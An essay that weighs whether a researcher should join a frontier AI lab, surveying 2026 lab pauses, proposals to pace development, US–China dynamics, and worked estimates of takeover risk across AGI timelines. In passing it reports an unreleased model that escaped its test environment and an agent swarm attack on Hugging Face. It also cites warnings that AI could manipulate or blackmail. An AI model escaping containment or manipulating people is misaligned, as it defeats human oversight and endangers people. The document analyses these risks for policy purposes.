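This reasoning is sound if rivals will rush regardless, because a lab that paused alone would only give a rival the lead. But if every lab reasons this way, each waits for the others to hold back, and all of them rush even if all would have preferred not to. The new condition also seldom applies in a close race, since the best public model typically leads for only about seven weeks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how it judges the size of its lead and of the danger.

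Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had simply broken its word. Many of them now expected the company to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

### What the labs held back in 2026

Since then, both front-runners have slowed down in several ways, and they have paused quite different things:

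| When | Lab | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Part of its frontier training | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| From September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear whether it has ended |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |
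| From November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

The first of these was the longest, but it probably slowed research the least. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, quotes Amodei as writing in October that holding Mythos back had likely lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is plausible, because in April OpenAI released a model that scored about as well as the one Anthropic released in June. But Anthropic's own researchers could presumably use Mythos in the meantime. The company gave up customers and attention, and its rivals had less to copy and chase, so the delay may have calmed the race more than it slowed Anthropic.

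Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. According to Axios, the pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for deployment and lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

The September pause was broader. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they didn't know whether other labs were following comparable standards. Brockman has also described a security sprint in which OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Later in September, the company dropped plans to release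 Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests.

These pauses followed accidents, so they are weaker evidence than a pause chosen while everything was going well. They may also have been a smaller sacrifice than they seem. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 plan. A lab that stops training can use the chips to serve customers. Even so, a company that planned to race whatever happened wouldn't have stopped training its best models. On this evidence, $r$ is well above zero for the lab the careful lab is most likely to displace.

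Anthropic's delay in November is the closest example so far of a lab using its lead for safety. Amodei insists that no safety incident caused it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are joining them. The company is training its sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei says the delay will grow if he isn't satisfied with the security work by January.

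Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this, because outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the day when pretraining begins. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, among the risks to investors. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something. But its products kept arriving, with new models on 22 September and 9 November, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. (Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.)

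The 14-day wait sets Anthropic back by less than 14 days, because research continues at the old pace in the meantime. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), the company will wait two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the period could grow. If Anthropic finishes a model every 90 days and each one makes its research a fifth faster, it would lose about 2.3 days of progress per model, or less than 3 percent. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. On the same assumptions, a lab would then lose 10 to 15 days per model, or 11 to 17 percent.

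The rule that a model must be two weeks old before it can help build the next one does little now, but it would matter far more if AI systems could build their successors within days. It would then limit the runaway progress that people with short timelines fear most. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Zvi quotes, extended the trend in release dates and got a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he questioned whether a daily schedule would make sense. The rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

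The outsiders who expected Anthropic to make no significant sacrifices were only slightly too pessimistic. Six weeks is 6 to 12 percent of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the risk.

### The calls to pace the frontier

Amodei wanted a slower pace because AI was helping to build its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he did not ask them to stop training.

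OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone nearly as far a few days earlier, on 6 September, when he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared standards. According to The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*, he added that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that this wouldn't be enough.

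Altman had also discussed a pause coordinated with rival labs with his staff before Amodei's essay appeared. He then supported Amodei in public, but said that pacing does not mean stopping. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed "deliberate pacing". The two front-runners disagreed about the law. Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and need the government's support, while Altman thinks the labs can start without an exemption from competition law.

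In November the proposals became more specific. Pachocki suggested on the 22nd that labs agree on a common ceiling for capability until they can monitor their models better. He would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Exame points out that labs test their models on different data, so their figures aren't comparable, and that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its score. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. Altman and Brockman endorsed limits of this kind on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced his delay and proposed legislation, but their statement contains no way of enforcing the limits. By early December the labs had issued many statements in favour of slowing down together but had made no joint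 agreement to do it.

### Does a front-runner help or hinder a joint slowdown?

A leading lab can propose a slowdown more credibly than a lab that is behind, because the leader has something to lose, while the other lab seems to want time to catch up. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators suggests that a leader's example can influence other labs.

The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks stopping would set the best example. In August he argued that the situation had become too dangerous for anyone to rationally do capabilities research at a frontier lab. He denied that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, because each person or lab that stops makes it easier for others to stop. Zvi, who quotes him, didn't agree that things had reached that point, but was much less confident than two weeks earlier. If Irving is right, a researcher who turns down a job at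 a frontier lab can help bring about a joint slowdown, though a refusal that nobody hears about would hardly influence a rival lab.

Hammond thinks the labs feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, mainly with each other and to a lesser extent with China. He proposes an industry body, with narrow exemptions from competition law, that could set standards and enforce coordinated delays. If the labs do see their situation that way, a leader's good example won't be enough, because each lab will want some assurance that the others are slowing down too.

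A leader can also make a slowdown harder to agree on by helping other companies reach the frontier. If each lab independently has an 80 percent chance of joining, two labs both join 64 percent of the time, and five all join only 33 percent. A careful lab that always joins doesn't lower these odds itself. But if a less willing company learns how to catch up from the careful lab's coding assistant, one more reluctant lab has to agree.

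Rivals may also distrust the leader's motives, since a freeze would preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. Such a record might reassure rivals, especially if they could verify it, but the evaluators who might do so still lack the full access that the labs promised.

### Chinese developers

Carlsmith thinks domestic regulation is the easier part of the problem. A national regulator could inspect each company's safety case and approve its next step without passing its secrets to competitors. Rival governments would find it much harder to set up such a regulator. If an international body had to judge whether an American model was safe, its staff would need to see how the model worked, and the United States would assume that China would soon know too. The country in the lead has the most secrets to lose,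 so a larger lead could make an international agreement harder to reach.

American labs could slow down on their own for only a limited time before Chinese labs caught up. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so a six-week delay at every American lab would leave a gap of about five and a half months. A delay of a year or two would close the gap if Chinese developers kept their current pace, but they would probably slow down somewhat because they learn partly from American models.

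Chip restrictions could give the leader more time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had stopped in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. These times would be longer if a pause also slowed the search for better algorithms, and shorter if AI sped it up. Amodei's plan depends on this kind of advantage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and protect American models against theft and imitation.

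The two governments have given him little encouragement. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. Alberto quotes China's *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. However, Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Carlsmith thinks cooperation is worth attempting even if it is unlikely, but he criticises people in AI safety who won't admit that a slowdown could let an authoritarian state gain permanent control. Someone who fears that outcome almost as much as extinction has a very low $v$ and, by the earlier arithmetic, will want to race even against a rival that would hold back.

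The recruiter's argument is therefore strongest when the rival is a Chinese developer, which may well race regardless and whose victory the researcher might dread. But if AGI is two years away, the lab she would help displace from the lead is probably OpenAI, which has already stopped training its best models at least once and has asked its rivals to agree on shared limits.

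## A worked estimate for three timelines

The researcher can now estimate both the risk she adds by making AGI arrive sooner and the risk she removes by helping the careful lab to lead. She does this for AGI arriving in 18 months, five years and fifteen years. All her inputs are illustrative, and the results are only arithmetic on them.

She needs a rule for how the value of time changes as AGI approaches. If AGI is $T$ months away, suppose that each month lost adds risk at the rate

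$$r(T)=kT^{-n}$$

where $k$ sets the overall scale and $n$ sets how much more a month is worth when little time is left. Fifteen years is ten times as long as 18 months, so she can choose $n$ by asking how many times more valuable a month would be on the shorter timeline. If it would be equally valuable, $n$ is 0. If it would be about three times as valuable, $n$ is 0.5, and if it would be ten times as valuable, $n$ is 1.

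A one-off gain that brings AGI forward by a fixed time $\Delta t$ adds risk of about $kT^{-n}\Delta t$. This is larger on short timelines for any positive $n$. A sustained speed-up by a fraction $g$ brings AGI forward by about $gT$, as in the forecasters' $eT$ rule, so it adds

$$gT\cdot kT^{-n}=gk\,T^{1-n}$$

This is larger on short timelines if $n$ is above 1, smaller if $n$ is below 1, and the same if $n$ is exactly 1. Two people can therefore agree that time becomes more valuable near AGI and still disagree about a sustained speed-up, because they disagree about whether that value rises faster than the timeline shrinks.

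Her earlier guess gave even odds to four views of how much preparation alignment needs. Under that guess, losing a month added about 0.7 points of risk with eighteen months left and 0.2 points with ten years left. That corresponds to an $n$ of about 0.6, so a one-off gain would do more harm on the short timeline than on the long one, and a sustained speed-up would do less. If she were sure that alignment needs at least five years, $n$ would be negative between eighteen months and five years, and even a one-off gain would do less harm on the short timeline.

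### The risk from a lost month

For the main calculation, she sets $n$ at 1 and $k$ at 4.5 percentage points, so halving the time left adds about 3 points of risk. This slope is a little under a third of the steepest one drawn from Greenblatt's estimates. Those estimates count only time spent on safety, so applying the slope to all the time before AGI is a further assumption.

The table also includes three other values of $n$, with $k$ adjusted so that a month of acceleration adds roughly the same risk on a five-year timeline in every row. The figures are percentage points of added takeover risk.

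| $n$ | Month lost, AGI in 18 months | Month lost, 5 years | Month lost, 15 years | 1% speed-up, AGI in 18 months | 1% speed-up, 5 years | 1% speed-up, 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.150 | 0.045 | 0.015 |

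In all four rows, having AGI in 18 months instead of fifteen years adds between 10 and 14 points of risk. So people who roughly agree about how much worse a short timeline is can disagree a hundredfold about how much a month matters on one timeline compared with the other. (None of the rows with $n$ at 1 or more can hold right up to AGI, because the risk would eventually pass 100 percent.)

One month is a convenient acceleration to assume, but real accelerations are hard to measure. In a 2023 exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post about training models on people's ratings of their answers, two participants estimated how much sooner AGI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. One said one to four weeks, because people would soon have noticed what language models could do anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. The other said eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the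 money ChatGPT attracted would go into AGI more directly than most AI investment does, and he allowed for a small chance that the release had changed the race much more.

With $n$ at 1 and 18 months to go, a shift of one to four weeks adds between 0.06 and 0.24 points of risk, and a shift of eight to sixteen weeks adds between 0.5 and 1. The estimates of the shift differ by a factor of up to sixteen, while moving between the shortest and longest timelines changes the harm by a factor of ten. Even for the most famous product launch in the field, better knowledge of when AGI will arrive would therefore resolve less of the uncertainty about the harm than the argument over timelines suggests.

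### The lead needed to break even

To compensate for the added risk, the push has to raise the careful lab's chance of leading. Suppose takeover risk is 10 percentage points lower if that lab leads. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* has the same gap in an invented example, which gives two rival countries risks of 50 and 60 percent. To break even, a one-off gain of a month then has to raise the lab's chance of leading by about 2.6 points on the 18-month timeline, 0.8 on the five-year one and 0.3 on the fifteen-year one. A sustained speed-up of 1 percent has to raise it by about 0.45 points on all three.

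The careful lab therefore needs ten times as much benefit from the month when AGI is 18 months away as when it is fifteen years away. But it may also get more, because its lead has less time to vanish. Suppose the lab is level with a single rival today, and luck will put one of them ahead by the time AGI arrives. If the typical gap is three months after one year and grows with the square root of time, as the distance covered by a random walk does, then an extra month of lead raises the lab's chance of leading by roughly

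$$\Delta p\approx\frac{0.4}{3\sqrt{T}}$$

with $T$ now in years. (The 0.4 is the height of a standard bell curve at its centre.) Rivals may also learn from the lab, which shrinks the extra month itself. The next table compares the rise she needs with the rise she gets, in percentage points.

| | AGI in 18 months | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise needed to break even | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
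| Rise if the lab keeps the whole month | 10.9 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Rise if rivals copy half of what remains each year | 3.8 | 0.2 | Almost 0 |

If the lab keeps its whole one-month lead, the push reduces risk on every timeline, and the benefit is largest relative to the harm when AGI is fifteen years away. Luck makes the lead less useful on a longer timeline, but the harm from losing a month shrinks even faster. If rivals gradually copy the method, the push is worthwhile only on the 18-month timeline.

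So the recruiter's argument that a short timeline favours the careful lab holds only if the lab's leads fade, but not too quickly. On these numbers, if rivals copy half of the remaining lead in less than about nine months, the push does harm on the 18-month timeline too.

There is one sign that rivals learn from Anthropic's products. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. These customers probably include other labs training their models on Claude's answers. How much those labs gained is unknown. But if rivals can train on the answers of a coding assistant, the careful lab that sells it could have less of a lead than its sales imply.

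The effect on AGI's date also depends on why the lead fades. If rivals copy the method, AGI still arrives a month sooner. If they find it independently, as they would have done anyway, the effect fades along with the lead.

Suppose half of the lead disappears every six months, so that an eighth is left after 18 months. The lead then reduces risk by 0.14 points. If it faded through copying, the lost month adds 0.26 points, and the push does harm. If it faded through independent discovery, AGI comes only an eighth of a month sooner, which adds 0.03 points, and the push reduces risk. (Both cases overstate the harm slightly, because time that only the careful lab has saved makes AGI arrive sooner only if that lab gets there first.)

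### One hire

The researcher is only one employee of a large company. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires in* (2026) cites Anthropic's filing with the US financial regulator, which put its workforce at 5,300 in late September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Suppose the careful lab is the same size and progress would be 4 percent slower without it, as in the example with five equal labs. Divided evenly among its employees, that 4 percent comes to about 0.00075 percent each.

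On that basis, she would bring AGI forward by six minutes if it is 18 months away, by 20 minutes if it is five years away, and by an hour if it is 15 years away. If $n$ is 1, she would add the same risk on each timeline, about one chance in three million. To break even, she would have to raise the lab's chance of leading by about one in 300,000.

This is far less than the 0.1 percent speed-up she assumed earlier. If each of the lab's 5,300 employees sped up the field by 0.1 percent, the lab would add 530 percent to the speed of the whole field. One participant in the exchange about ChatGPT similarly objected to attributing large effects to single events, because he thought those effects would add up to far more than the total change in investment. He later conceded that effects can legitimately add up to more than the overall variation, since some push in opposite directions. Adding up the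 effects is still a useful check for anyone estimating their own importance.

A person who invents training methods is probably worth many average employees, some of whom work in sales or law. AI may have widened the difference. According to Mint, Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. One more good engineer may therefore direct far more work than before. But if computing power or the number of experiments the lab can run now limits progress, one more engineer may change very little. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, so these figures don't show which of these is true.

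If she speeds up the field by 0.1 percent, she adds 0.0045 points of risk on every timeline and needs to raise the lab's chance of leading by about one in 2,200. Whether she does good or harm depends on how much of her work stays with the lab, and hardly at all on how much she contributes. If she is ten times as productive, she adds roughly ten times as much to both the speed of the field and the lab's lead. Being one of thousands therefore doesn't excuse her, nor does being unusually talented make her case worse.

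What she would otherwise do may matter more than either effect. Carlsmith wrote that a lot of his uncertainty about joining Anthropic came from whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere. Suppose a thousand people work on safety, and that adding 0.1 percent to their number reduces risk as much as adding 0.1 percent to the time they have. If she would otherwise have been an average member of that group, the safety work she doesn't do adds 0.0045 points of risk, about 130 times the harm an average employee does by speeding up the field. An extra person probably helps less than extra time for everyone, since some steps can't go faster with more staff. But even if the extra person helps only a tenth as much, the lost safety work would add far more risk than the six minutes of speedup.

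### Which assumptions reverse the answer

The last table covers the training method again. In the starting case, the method gives the careful lab a month's lead, rivals close half of the remaining lead each year by copying the method, and AGI arrives a month sooner. The safety gap is 10 points, and $n$ is 1. Each later row changes one assumption. The figures are changes in takeover risk in percentage points, and positive figures mean the risk rises.

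| Assumption | AGI in 18 months | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −0.13 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Half the month survives as earlier arrival | −0.26 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| A tenth of the month survives | −0.36 | −0.01 | +0.003 |
| $n$ is 0 | −0.31 | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| $n$ is 2 | +0.50 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Safety gap is 3 points | +0.14 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Rivals copy half of the lead every six months | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
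| Rivals copy nothing | −0.83 | −0.52 | −0.32 |
| Every lab gets the method at once | +0.26 | +0.08 | +0.03 |

The answer for 18 months is the least stable. It reverses if the safety gap is below about 6.7 points or if $n$ is above about 1.3, and she has little reason to be confident about either value. Her earlier estimate of the gap, based on how likely each lab is to spend a lead on safety, ran from 3 points to nearly 8, and most of that range is below 6.7.

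Anthropic's prospectus doesn't support a large gap. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads it as a plan to have AI improve AI, from a company that expects to lose to its rivals otherwise and won't slow the frontier by itself. But about five weeks after filing, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model without waiting for anyone else. A company writing for investors has reasons to play down how much it would sacrifice, so the prospectus may understate the gap. Carlsmith himself raises another reason his 10 points could be too high. Two developers' alignment efforts may fail independently, so a careful leader doesn't remove the danger from the runner-up. If the risk is 50 percent with the careful lab leading, and the runner-up's system then has a 10 percent chance of ruining a future that went well, the total risk is 55 percent, which halves the gap.

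Lower pass-through always helps the case for acceleration, but on the 18-month timeline pass-through has less time to fall naturally. On the five-year timeline, the push becomes harmless if less than about a quarter of the month survives. If outside inputs to research grow 1.2-fold a year, about 40 percent survives, which is too much for the push to be harmless. If they grow 2.2-fold, as in Kwa's model, only 2 percent survives.

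Such growth also changes the $T^{1-n}$ rule. If inputs grow 2.2-fold a year, speeding up the field by 1 percent brings AGI forward by three to five days on all three timelines, much like a one-off gain. With $n = 1$, the speed-up does about seven times as much harm when AGI is 18 months away as when it is fifteen years away, whereas under the original rule the harm was the same for both.

She doesn't know which timeline is right, so she still has to combine them. If she gives the three equal odds, the push in the starting case reduces takeover risk by about 0.015 points on average. The benefit comes entirely from the 18-month timeline, and the harm on the other two cancels most of it. The push is worthwhile only if she gives the 18-month timeline more than about a one in four chance, assuming she splits the remaining probability equally between five and fifteen years.
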